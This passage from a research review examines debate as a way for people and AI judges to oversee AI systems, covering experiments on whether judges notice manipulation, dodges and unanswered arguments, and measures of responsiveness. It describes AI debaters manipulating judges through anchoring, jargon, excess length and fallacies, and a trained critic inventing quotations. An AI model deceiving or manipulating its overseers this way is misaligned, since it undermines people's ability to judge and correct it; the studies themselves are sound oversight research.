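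Liu and colleagues tested judges in a setting closer to oversight. They generated 68 debates about four detective stories with known culprits. Four debates, one per story, were ordinary. In the other 64, one side used one of four kinds of manipulation: anchoring the judge to the facts presented at the start, writing at unnecessary length, using impressive jargon or reasoning fallaciously. The manipulative side accused the real culprit in half of these debates and an innocent suspect in the other half. Each of 369 participants judged one debate without reading the original story, and could earn a small bonus by choosing the side that accused the real culprit.

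Judges chose the first speaker 67% of the time when the first speaker was manipulative and 50% of the time when the second speaker was. The average gain from manipulation is half of that difference, 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

This average is hard to interpret because 71% of judges in the ordinary debates chose the first speaker. Compared with that baseline, manipulation didn't help the first speaker but gained the second about 21 percentage points. Only 72 people judged the ordinary debates, so this imbalance may be due to chance. If it is real, it may be related to the second speaker having the last word.

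After giving their verdict, judges said whether they had noticed any biased debating, which side seemed more biased, and what kind of behaviour they had noticed.

| Manipulation | Shift towards that side, in points | 95% interval | Noticed any bias | Named the side | Named the type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 | 57% | 32% | 8% |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 | 54% | 24% | 8% |
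| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 | 49% | 28% | 8% |
| Excess length | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 | 61% | 35% | 21% |
| All four | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 | 55% | 30% | 11% |
| None | – | – | 49% | – | – |

The fallacy debates are the most relevant here because the straw man was one of the seven fallacies in them. The interval for their estimate includes zero, so the experiment doesn't establish that fallacies on their own influence human judges. It also doesn't show that fallacies matter less than length or jargon, since the four estimates are too uncertain to rank.

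The detection figures overstate how well judges noticed bias. In the fallacy debates, 54% of judges reported bias, but so did almost half the judges of ordinary debates, where nobody had planted any, so the two rates are barely distinguishable. Of the 41 judges who reported bias in the fallacy debates, 18 named the right side, compared with about 20 expected if all 41 had guessed at random.

Judges who identified the manipulative side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for other judges. Noticing the manipulation may have protected them from it. But they answered the questions about bias after giving their verdict, so rejecting a side's case may instead, or also, have made them readier to call that side biased.

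These figures can go into the model of when a dodge pays, as an illustration. Treat manipulation as the dodge. It wins 63.2% of the time when the judge doesn't identify the side and 47.7% when the judge does. An ordinary debater wins 50% on average, because every debate has one winner. The threshold is then

(0.632 − 0.5) / (0.632 − 0.477) ≈ 0.85

Judges would have to identify the manipulative side about 85% of the time for manipulation to stop being an advantage, but they did so only 30% of the time. The 85% threshold is based on the assumption that noticing the manipulation caused the whole drop from 63% to 48%. If it caused only part of the drop, the threshold is higher.

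Judges who identified the manipulative side were about as accurate as the rest (52% against 51%). This is largely because the study was designed so that the manipulative side was right in half the debates, so marking it down would lead judges to the right answer as often as the wrong one. Real dodges may be more informative, because a debater with a good answer has less reason to avoid giving it.

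The judges' explanations fit Rogers and Norton's account well. Liu and colleagues classified 242 explanations by the main reason given. The most common reason was who had the opportunity to commit the crime (92 explanations), followed by physical evidence (56). Only 17 rested mainly on how well the two sides had argued. Most judges were thinking about the suspects, as listeners to a political debate think about the candidates. That is a reasonable way to solve a mystery, but it leaves little attention for checking whether one side answered the other.

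### Why the detective debates are an imperfect test

Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulative side and moved none of them away. The 8.6 points therefore come from manipulations that had already worked on at least one AI judge, and an average attempt might achieve less.

They also regenerated any debate in which an AI judge scored either side below 27 out of 30 on a rubric. Responsiveness was one of the rubric's six categories, so a debater who ignored the opponent would have struggled to pass. The experiment therefore mostly shows how people react to bad reasoning in debates where both sides reply to each other.

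Straw men make up an unknown share of the fallacies, and most of the other six types, such as hasty generalization, have little to do with answering an opponent. The questionnaire didn't mention straw men, and described the fallacy condition as "one selected reasoning shortcut as a recurring reasoning pattern". A judge who had spotted a straw man might well not have recognised it from that description, so the figure of 8% for judges who named the type probably understates how many saw something wrong.

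The cases were also hard, because the innocent suspect in each was the one whom readers of the original mystery had most often wrongly accused. Judges were right only about 52% of the time overall. They were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, the speaking order was fixed for each story and there were only four stories, so the two in which the truthful side went first may have been easier.

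### Whether hearing the other side is enough

If judges often fail to notice missing replies, they may also fail to benefit from good ones, as an early experiment seemed to show. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), readers saw arguments for a right and a wrong answer, followed by a round of counter-arguments. They did no better than people who saw no arguments. Later experiments, including the 2023 debates, found that debate could help, but they let judges ask questions and follow the exchange for longer. The 2022 result is therefore better evidence about one short format than about debate in general.

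Judges' existing opinions might also lead them to discount a good reply to their own side. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. These judges assessed factual claims about the disease before and after three rounds with GPT-4o, which either debated both sides or acted as a single consultant. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged (61.4% before, 60.0% after).

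Debate beat consultancy by 15.2 points among mainstream judges and by 4.7 points among sceptics, though the second difference is not statistically significant. Sceptics improved by seven points after debates, but they also improved after consultancy. Mainstream judges got worse after consultancy. Those who began with the right answer kept it only 39.5% of the time when the consultant argued against it.

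An opponent evidently stops people from being persuaded to abandon the truth. But the judges may not have been weighing the replies, because hearing a case for each answer could have the same effect. Rahman and colleagues had two AI models look for persuasion strategies in the transcripts. Both identified the use of conflicting evidence in about two thirds of the debates, but arguments about inconsistencies or fallacies in only 7% or 8%, so judges seldom heard a debater explain what was wrong with the other side's reasoning.

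Judges' prior confidence also seems to matter. Judges who began with little confidence in a wrong answer switched to the right one in 61.5% of debates, compared with only a third for those who began very confident. The confident judges may have paid less attention to the side they disagreed with, or they may have faced more misleading claims.

### What raises detection

The largest improvements came from changing what people attend to. Telling listeners to check whether a speaker answered the question raised detection of the drugs dodge from 39% to 69%, and keeping the question on screen raised it from 39% to 88%. Larger mismatches are easier to notice, but debaters choose how far to stray from the point, so judges can't rely on a mismatch being large. Having something at stake may also help, judging by Bizer and colleagues' findings on elections in people's own states, but a bonus of only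 50 cents wasn't enough in the detective debates.

Experience seems to help less than one might expect. Rogers and Norton found that people who had voted in the 2008 presidential election missed as many dodges as those who hadn't. In the detective debates, judges who said they had judged or taken part in debates before were no more accurate than the others. Judges who were familiar with the kind of manipulation used on them fell for it as often as those who weren't.

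Encouraging suspicion in general could backfire. In the detective debates, 55% of judges reported bias when one side was manipulative and 49% when neither was. If half of all debates contained manipulation, a judge's report of bias would raise the probability of manipulation from 50% to only 53% (0.55 / (0.55 + 0.49) ≈ 0.53). Judges who punished debaters based on such reports would punish fair debaters almost as often as manipulative ones.

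A more specific task should produce fewer false alarms. Liu and colleagues propose asking judges to assess the evidence, the logic and the responses to counter-arguments before they give a verdict. Similar checklists have made courtroom judges' decisions more consistent, but nobody appears to have tested the proposal on people judging AI debates. Based on the experiment with the question on screen, it may also help to place the opponent's argument next to the reply, so that the judge doesn't have to remember it.

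The wording of such a reminder would matter. Rogers and Norton warn that the captions in televised debates are often as vague as "the economy", which could make a dodge harder to spot, because an answer can fit the caption without fitting the question. In the debate about Pashkov's arms sale, the reminder "the invoice" would have made Debater B's last speech look responsive, since B quoted the passage in which Pashkov pockets it. A fuller reminder, such as "Pashkov planted the invoice so that the police would blame the Cubans", would have shown that B never disputed the point.

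## Whether AI judges notice, and what rebuttals add to their verdicts

Training by debate needs far more verdicts than people could supply, so AI models will give most of them. If those models overlook unanswered arguments as often as people do, training will reward debaters for leaving arguments unanswered. No published experiment appears to have directly measured how often AI judges overlook them. The nearest substitute is a competition to build systems that recognise evasive answers in political interviews.

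### Recognising an evasive answer

*SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition, called CLARITY. The data come from 287 interviews that four US presidents gave between 2006 and 2023. ChatGPT split questions with several parts into single questions, and trained annotators gave each answer one of nine labels. *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) describes how the labels fall into three classes, and *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) gives each class's share of the training data.

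| Class | Labels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clear reply | Explicit | 31% |
| Ambivalent | Implicit, general, partial, dodging, deflection | 59% |
| Clear non-reply | Declining to answer, claiming ignorance, asking for clarification | 10% |

*SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) gives the example of an interviewer asking how something changes Finland's place in the world. The reply begins, "Well, first of all, the context in which I said that was". The speaker sounds cooperative but starts explaining an earlier remark.

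Teams competed on a score called macro-F1. For a single class,

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

where *TP* counts the answers a system correctly put in the class, *FP* those it wrongly put there and *FN* those it wrongly left out. Macro-F1 is the average over all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. A system that called every answer ambivalent would be right 59% of the time on the training data but would score only about 0.25.

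The best system scored 0.89 on the three classes, and the next two scored 0.85. On the nine labels, the winner scored 0.68 and the runner-up 0.61. The winning team chose among the nine labels first and then looked up the class, so confusing a dodge with a deflection didn't lower its three-class score, since both are ambivalent. These systems are evidently much better at detecting evasion than at identifying its type, and a debate judge mostly needs to detect it. The top teams used models from around the start of 2026, so current models may well do better.

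The scoring was generous, however, because two annotators labelled each of the 237 test answers and a system got credit for matching either of them. People also disagreed about the harder cases. In an earlier check, Thomas and colleagues measured agreement among three annotators who labelled the same 317 answers. Fleiss's kappa (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance) was 0.97 for telling clear replies from clear non-replies, but 0.71 for telling clear replies from ambivalent ones. *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* reports that its system also had most trouble separating clear replies from ambivalent ones, which is the boundary where a dodge that sounds like an answer would fall.

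The competition also gave its systems two advantages that a debate judge lacks. Their task was to look for evasion, as it was for the listeners whom Rogers and Norton told to check whether the speakers answered. And they received one short question at a time, whereas a judge must first find the opponent's arguments in a transcript and work out which matter.

The nine labels also don't cover peripheral rebuttals. If an interviewer asks whether the bridge's second cable is cracked, "No, that mark is a scratch" is an explicit reply. But the same sentence fails as a rebuttal to the case for closing the bridge, because one cracked cable is enough reason to close it. A system could score perfectly on CLARITY and still accept that rebuttal.

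### Rating speeches that answer nobody

Research on AI models as judges of debating skill leaves a similar gap. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 models with human raters on 631 speeches, averaging about 600 words, on 76 controversial topics. Expert debaters delivered 152 of the speeches, and older automatic systems produced or assembled the rest. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech for its side.

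Several models agreed with individual people about as much as people agreed with one another, and Alibaba's Qwen-72B agreed with them slightly more. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did poorly, but larger models were not always better. OpenAI's o3 did worse than several simpler models. The stronger models ranked speeches much as people did but gave lower scores, especially to machine-written speeches. Qwen-72B gave speeches from GPT-2, a 2019 model, an average of about 1.5, almost two points below the human ratings.

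The five best AI judges also rated new speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of the expert debaters. This may partly reflect differences in structure, because the human speeches were transcripts of recordings, while GPT-4.1 wrote neat paragraphs with an opening, three arguments and a summary. No people rated the new speeches for comparison.

Sternlicht and colleagues used only opening speeches, which don't respond to an opponent, and they call judging later turns an open challenge. Their results show that models can rate a case for its strength and relevance to the topic. The study did not test whether a model can tell that a reply distorts the other side's argument or refutes only a side point, or that an argument from two speeches ago never got an answer. The raters also gave a single overall score, so even a model that matched them perfectly might be responding to style.

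### A critic before a weaker judge

Verdicts offer an indirect way to study replies. If judges notice and use good rebuttals, removing the rebuttals should make their verdicts worse.

Elasky and colleagues ran this test in 2026. A proposer model solves a problem. The same model, acting as critic, reads the solution and says whether it agrees and why. The proposer and critic then give two rounds of simultaneous speeches, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. Neither debater has to defend an assigned side. The instructions for the code problems describe the exchange as a collaborative review, which both debaters can win if the solution is correct and the critic says so.

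The problems were 976 programming tasks with hidden tests and 120 logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. Each puzzle shows a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Judges saw the whole problem, so the critic could help them only by pointing out something they had missed.

The main comparison was with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution with no critic. The researchers also tried shorter versions of both formats, without the two rounds of speeches. In the short debate, the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening assessment.

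| Debaters and judge | Problems | Gain from debate over consultancy | Same verdict with and without rebuttals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 96.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 94.1% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points | 93.6% |
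| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 86.6% |

The gains are in macro-F1, multiplied by 100. The first three are statistically significant and the last two are not. With only 120 puzzles, the estimates for Gemini and Opus are rough. The 95% intervals run from about 6 to 23 points for Gemini and from about 6 to 26 for Opus.

Where debate helped, it mainly reduced how often judges accepted wrong solutions. Gemini 3 Flash wrongly accepted a solution in 18.3% of cases after consultancy and 8.3% after debate. The rate fell from 27.7% to 18.5% for Opus 4.5 and from 16.0% to 8.7% for Qwen3.5-35B. Wrong rejections changed little. Reducing wrong acceptances is more useful for training, because a model rewarded for wrong solutions learns to produce more of them.

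The critic partly made up for a weak judge. When Elasky and colleagues gave the Qwen3.5-122B transcripts to a judge as capable as the debaters, debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The score after debate barely changed (0.833 to 0.837), but the score after consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.805. Simpler wording in the judge's instructions also reduced the advantage with the original judge, to 7.3 points, which the researchers consider the more reliable estimate.

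Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening assessment. Removing the rebuttals changed the share of solutions judged wrongly from 12.1% to 11.3% for Qwen3.5-35B, from 8.3% to 9.2% for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 19.3% to 20.0% for Opus 4.5. None of the three judges had a statistically detectable change in macro-F1.

### How many debates contained a dispute

The 94% to 99% agreement between full and shortened debates is less striking because it includes debates in which the critic agreed with the proposer, and these were the majority. By the researchers' counts, Gemini's critic disputed the solution in only 30% of debates, Qwen3.5-122B's in 23% and Opus's in 21%. In the other debates there was no opposing argument to rebut, so a judge had little reason to change its verdict.

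Removing the rebuttals changed 7 of Opus 4.5's 119 verdicts. The critic disputed about 25 solutions, so if all seven changes came in disputed debates, rebuttals affected roughly 28% of the verdicts in those debates. The same calculation gives 16% for Qwen3.5-35B and 3% for Gemini 3 Flash. These are upper limits, since some verdicts changed even when the debaters agreed. In one such debate, the judge rejected a correct program because of a bug it had invented, even though the line just above ruled that bug out.

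The changes also went in both directions and left accuracy about the same, so the finding that these rebuttals didn't help still holds. But 25 disputed puzzles are too few to rule out a worthwhile benefit.

Rebuttals clearly affected Qwen3-4B, the weakest judge. They moved 104 of its verdicts from rejecting the solution to accepting it, and 28 the other way. Its total errors barely changed, because it rejected fewer correct solutions but accepted more wrong ones. The rebuttals seem to have made it more likely to accept a solution, whether or not the solution was right.

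### Checking a claim or summarising it

Elasky and colleagues think debate helps under two conditions. The critic must tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge does when it sees only the solution. The judge must also treat the critic's objection as a claim to check. Both conditions held for the three pairings that benefited and failed for the two that didn't.

To see how judges reached their verdicts, the researchers had Claude Opus read transcripts and answer a fixed list of questions, such as whether the judge had done its own derivation. The table shows how often judges did some checking of their own before reaching a correct verdict.

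| Judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The last two judges checked less after a critic had spoken. They tended to restate what the debaters had said and base their verdicts on that.

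One programming task shows how a judge can check a claim. The program had to build a tree with a given number of nodes and a given total, but it accepted totals that no such tree can have. Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample cases in the problem and approved the program. With one, it read that the smallest possible total for *n* nodes is 2*n* − 1, worked this out for itself, and tried a three-node case that neither debater had mentioned. The tree's total was 5, more than the program had been asked for, so the judge rejected the program.

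In another task, the judge, gpt-oss-20B, missed a correct objection. The critic's last speech pointed out that the program gives the wrong output when the input is zero. The judge wrote out a table of test cases, in which it wrongly claimed that the program has a special rule for zero. It then rebutted a different formula, from one of the critic's earlier speeches, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. The researchers describe this as the judge rebutting a straw man.

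The checking rates come from one AI reviewer's labels, and no person has verified a sample of them. The reviewer was a version of Claude Opus, as was one of the judges with a near-perfect rate. Each rate is based on 51 to 89 reviews, so it could be off by 10 to 13 points from sampling error alone. That error is too small to explain a fall from 82% to 31%. But the experiment had only five pairings, and both conditions failed together in two of them, so it can't show which condition matters more.

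The last two columns suggest that rebuttals may prompt weak judges to check more often. Qwen3-4B checked in 25% of cases when it saw only the critic's opening and in 53% when it saw the full debate. gpt-oss-20B went from 16% to 31%, a difference that could be mostly noise. The extra checking did not improve accuracy, perhaps because weaker judges often got the checks wrong or used them to justify a verdict that was already mistaken.

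### People and AI models judging the same debates

Carro and colleagues showed human and AI judges debates on the same 100 pairs of claims about science and technology. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the true claim in each pair, and another argued for the false one. They divided the 507 human participants among five versions of the experiment, including consultancy and group discussion. Each person chose a claim before reading anything and chose again afterwards.

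The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed is likely to pick the false claim about how the United States regulated them. This let them test whether debate corrects mistaken judges and whether it misleads judges who were right.

The AI judges in this table received no instructions about what to believe.

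| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The paper's title says that weaker AI models do not correct their judgments through debate, which is too strong because GPT-5.2 improved. Many of the facts were probably also in the larger models' training data, which left them little room to improve. Claude Sonnet 4 was right much more often than people, even after the debates made it less accurate. The best evidence for the title comes from Gemma, a small model whose accuracy dropped from 72% to slightly below chance.

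To give AI judges more to correct, the researchers also told them to hold either the true or the false general belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy then rose from 50.3% to 60.1%, and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%. Claude Sonnet 4 became more certain of whatever it had been told. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when it started with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it started with the false one. Judges were told both to keep to their assigned perspective and to abandon it if they met strong enough reasons, so some of the differences between models may reflect how they balanced these conflicting instructions.

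In earlier work from 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that when nothing was hidden from the judge, debate could even reduce accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that Gemma may have been too weak to evaluate the arguments and Claude Sonnet 4 too close in ability to the debaters to learn from them, but they didn't vary the ability gap directly. Human judges don't fit this pattern neatly, since they gained the most among the judges in the table even though their gap with Claude Opus 4.5 was presumably the largest on these topics.

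The experiment can't show whether replies caused that gain, because no group read only the opening statements. People might have improved just as much after reading one paragraph for each claim.

### Unnecessary rebuttals or poor ones

The rebuttals in the 2026 code and logic debates may have added nothing because the judges could check the solutions themselves. Once the critic had pointed out a possible error, a capable judge could test the objection against the problem without further argument, even if it couldn't solve the problem itself. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles alone and Opus 4.5 solved 28.8%, but testing a proposed rule against worked examples is much easier than finding the rule.

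The mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues (2026) supports this explanation. Letting the solver rebut the critic helped only when the researchers restricted the judge's reasoning, which left the judge unlikely to solve a problem alone. The standard judge could solve about two thirds of such problems itself. With the rebuttal, the solver trained under the restricted judge became almost as accurate as one trained under the standard judge without a rebuttal.

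The other possibility is that the rebuttals were poor. Elasky and colleagues publish two transcripts in which a critic wrongly attacks a correct solution and then ignores the answer. In one, the critic misread a 6 in the proposer's grid as a 7. The proposer quoted the row again, and the critic repeated the accusation without rechecking it. In the other, the critic traced a program by hand and left out a step that reduces a counter. The proposer named the missing step, and the critic presented the same trace again. Under the sorting procedure, both critics' replies count as repetition, but the proposers replied directly, so even these debates contained one good rebuttal each.

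Two examples chosen to illustrate critics' mistakes can't show how common such replies were. Nobody appears to have rated how well the rebuttals in these debates responded to the opposing arguments.

Older evidence also suggests that a judge's ability to check isn't the whole explanation. In Arnesen and colleagues' debates, a second turn didn't help even though the judge couldn't read the story and had to rely on the debaters.

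A result from the mathematics experiment suggests that a judge may also fail to use good replies. Kenton and colleagues trained the critic with the correct answers available and rewarded it for leading the judge to the true verdict. The same model learned to sort right solutions from wrong ones accurately when that was its only task, but it made slow progress at convincing the judge, possibly because the judge's votes were hard to change or noisy.

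The judges' ability to check seems the better explanation for the three pairings in which debate helped, since those judges did check and usually followed a critic that knew more than they did. It explains the other two pairings less well. Those judges checked much less and might have benefited from a critic's help, but their critics had no real advantage over them.

### An experiment that could tell them apart

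The two explanations imply different effects for a good rebuttal, so a researcher could tell them apart by varying the quality of the reply. The experiment would use only debates in which the critic disputes the solution. For each debate, the solution and the critic's opening would stay the same, and the judge would see one of three endings: no rebuttal, a direct answer from the side that is right, or a fluent reply of the same length from that side that misses the point. Raters who don't know the correct verdict could use the sorting procedure to confirm which replies are direct.

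The same judge would evaluate each ending twice, once with its full reasoning ability and once with its reasoning restricted, as in the mathematics experiment.

- If rebuttals are unnecessary for judges that can check, direct answers will help the restricted judge and leave the other unchanged.
- If the earlier rebuttals were simply poor, direct answers will help both.
- If direct answers work no better than fluent misses with either judge, the judges aren't using the content of the replies.

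The researcher could also ask each judge, after its verdict, which arguments went unanswered. This would be the first direct measurement of how often AI judges notice unanswered arguments.

The experiment would need more disputed cases than the logic puzzles provided. Suppose a direct answer corrects 10% of verdicts and makes another 4% wrong. A test that compares verdicts on the same debates would need about 300 disputed debates for an 80% chance of detecting that effect at the 5% significance level. Opus's critic disputed about 25 puzzles, and Qwen3.5-122B's critic disputed about 220 programs.

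Even a clear answer would apply only to verdicts on completed debates. Elasky and colleagues did not train debaters, and they caution that speeches with no effect on a verdict may still be valuable in training. A critic whose claims are rebutted during training might learn to avoid claims that are easy to refute. Kenton and colleagues saw little sign of this in their training runs, where the critic facing the weakened judge invented quotations even when the solver had a turn to respond.

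## Measuring responsiveness by shared words and meaning

People can label every reply in a few hundred debates, but training can produce many thousands. Some measures use only the transcript, comparing the words or meaning of a reply with what came earlier, so nobody has to list the arguments or match each reply to the one it answers. Researchers developed three of these measures for public debates, mathematics lessons and AI debates on policy questions. Nobody appears to have tested them on debates with a less informed judge and a known right answer, so using them for oversight is an extrapolation.

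### Taking up an opponent's words

*Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) analysed 108 American debates from the Intelligence Squared series. In each debate, one team of experts argues for a motion and another argues against it. Each speaker gives a seven-minute introduction, the teams then argue with each other and take questions for about half an hour, and each speaker has two minutes to conclude. The audience votes before and after the debate, and the team that gains more support wins.

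The method starts by finding each team's talking points, the single words it uses much more than the other team in the introductions. A program drops grammatical words such as "the", reduces the rest to their stems and calculates how much the teams' odds of using each word differ, allowing for chance. The 20 words with the largest difference in each team's favor become its talking points. In a debate on whether millennials "don't stand a chance", one team's talking points included "debt" and "boomer", while the other's included "economy" and "volunteer".

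Zhang and colleagues then measured what share of each team's words in the discussion came from its own talking points and what share came from its opponents'. Teams still used their own points more than their opponents', but they used their own less than in their introductions and their opponents' more. In one exchange, a team said that millennials volunteer more than any other generation and care about helping people in need. The other team replied that millennials volunteer for college applications or because their schools require it. The measure detects this undercut because the reply repeats the word "volunteer".

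Zhang and colleagues define a discussion point as a word that one team first introduces during the discussion and the other team then uses at least twice, since a single use may just repeat the opponent's wording. Only 3% of newly introduced words qualified, or about ten per debate. Winning teams adopted more of their opponents' discussion points than losing teams did (*p* < 0.01).

A debater can adopt an opponent's word without answering the argument, so three annotators read a sample of 50 discussion points in context. Opponents had challenged the point in 26 cases, about half the sample, and supported it in seven. Four cases were unclear, and the annotators rejected the other 13 as invalid. They found that many supposed discussion points were words that referred to different ideas in different places. Zhang and colleagues report that 78% of adoptions were challenges, apparently excluding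 the invalid and unclear cases.

These word counts predicted the winner 63% of the time, or 65% when the program selected the most informative counts. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and predictions based on the audience's laughter and applause were right 60% of the time. This is mildly encouraging for debate, because it suggests that human audiences favour teams that take up their opponents' points. But a team with a better case may find it easier to answer the other side. Teams also won by persuading the audience, so the winners were not necessarily right.

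Another study from the same year points the other way. Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016), in *Winning Arguments*, used ChangeMyView, an online forum where people explain an opinion and invite others to change it. They paired each reply that changed the poster's mind with the most similar unsuccessful reply to the same post. The successful replies shared a smaller fraction of their content words with the original post, even when the researchers cut both replies to the same length. Tan and colleagues suggest that different content words can signal new information or a new perspective.

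### How well a reply fits the previous turn

Counting shared words also misses replies that paraphrase. In *Measuring Conversational Uptake*, Demszky, Liu and colleagues (2021) developed a measure that can recognise some of these. Uptake is the extent to which a speaker builds on what the other person has just said, for example by answering a question or rephrasing a remark. A reply that shows uptake should be easy to tell apart from one taken at random from somewhere else.

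They trained a small language model, BERT, on 259,000 pairs of turns from lessons, tutoring sessions and telephone conversations. For each real pair, the model also saw three false ones, made by combining the first turn with a random reply. It learned to estimate the probability *f*(*s*, *t*) that *t* is the real reply to *s*. The uptake score is

uptake(*s*, *t*) = log 2 + ½[log *f*(*s*, *t*) + E log(1 − *f*(*s*, *t*′))]

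where *t*′ is a random reply and E means the average over random replies. (The paper prints a minus sign before the ½. This seems to be a slip, because better-fitting replies would then score lower.)

If the model can't distinguish real replies from random ones, it gives them all a probability of one half and the score is zero. If it gives the real reply 0.9 and every random reply 0.1, the score is about 0.59 in natural logarithms, close to the maximum of 0.69. The part of the score that comes from random replies is the same for every possible reply to a given turn, so in practice Demszky and colleagues use *f*(*s*, *t*) itself as the score.

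To validate the measure, they asked experts in mathematics teaching to rate 2,246 exchanges between pupils and teachers as low, mid or high in uptake, with three raters for each exchange. The uptake score had a Spearman's ρ of 0.540 with the average rating, where 1 means that both rank the exchanges in the same order and 0 means no relationship. The share of the pupil's words that the teacher repeated did almost as well, at 0.523, while a standard comparison of the meanings of the two whole turns reached only 0.390. The raters didn't agree closely with each other either, as each rater's scores had an average correlation of 0.474 with those of the other two.

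The extra complexity did help in written one-to-one tutoring, which is closer to an oversight debate than a noisy classroom. Sessions with higher uptake scores got slightly better ratings from students and from the tutors' manager, but repeating the student's words was not clearly related to either rating.

Demszky and colleagues note that the measure misses rare and "semantically deep" uptake. In one exchange, a pupil points out that the teacher wrote a one instead of a two. The teacher says "yes i did. thank you" and corrects the work, which would be the equivalent of a concession in a debate. The experts' ratings put this reply in the top quarter for uptake, but the model's score put it in the bottom quarter.

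In *Measuring the Quality of Answers in Political Q&As with Large Language Models*, Alvarez and Morrier (2025) applied a similar idea to a less cooperative setting than the classroom, Question Period in the Canadian House of Commons, where opposition members question the government. They scored an answer by how easily a model, given the question, could pick it out from a random set. Some answers were only weakly connected to the question, but answers in general fitted far better than random replies would. This is a weak test of responsiveness, because a minister who dodges a question about a bridge will probably still talk about transport.

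The test would be even easier to pass in an oversight debate, where both sides discuss one question throughout. A researcher could make it harder by choosing the alternatives more carefully. If the opponent argued that the bridge has cracked cables, the alternatives could be replies from other debates about the same bridge in which the opponent argued that it is too narrow. A speech that fits both openings equally well probably doesn't answer either closely. Nobody seems to have tried this on AI debates.

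### Similarity to earlier claims

A debater who ignores the opponent may fill the time by repeating old points. *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (Lai, 2026) measured how closely AI debaters return to claims already made. A language model extracts one to four claims from each turn. An embedding model then converts each claim into a vector, a list of numbers, so that claims with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, equals 1 when they point the same way.

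Each new claim gets its highest cosine similarity to any claim from an earlier turn. The average of these values is the turn's prior-argument similarity:

score = (1/*n*) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(*c*ᵢ, *p*ⱼ)

Here *c*ᵢ is one of the *n* claims in the turn, and *p*ⱼ is one of the earlier claims. The following example uses invented similarities between two claims in a turn and three earlier claims.

| New claim | Opponent: "Two cables have cracks" | Opponent: "One cracked cable is too many" | Own side: "The bridge is a landmark" | Highest |
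|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Residents love this landmark" | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| "The margin assumes lorries" | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.56 |

The turn scores (0.92 + 0.56) / 2 = 0.74. The remark about the landmark raises the score more than the undercut does, because the comparison includes earlier claims from the speaker's own side. If it used only the opponent's claims, the two highest values would be 0.40 and 0.56, for a score of 0.48. That version would be closer to a measure of responsiveness, but Lai, who was studying repetition, doesn't report it.

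The experiment used 71 motions from the World Universities Debating Championship, each debated in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 debated with two models on each side, and each model took two turns of four or five sentences. Each model kept the same role in all six versions of a motion, so that the comparison between languages wouldn't depend on which model spoke when.

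Chinese debates scored higher than English ones, at 0.708 against 0.662. When Lai translated 30 of the Chinese debates into English and scored them again, the gap shrank from 0.047 to 0.009. Most of the gap evidently came from how the embedding model handles Chinese, or from the wording, rather than from the debaters' ideas. Whether the other four languages scored above or below English depended on the embedding model. Scores also rise during a debate, because later turns have more earlier claims to match. No fixed score can therefore mark a debate as repetitive, and comparisons are fair only between turns at the same stage, in the same language and with the same embedding model.

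### What a high similarity means

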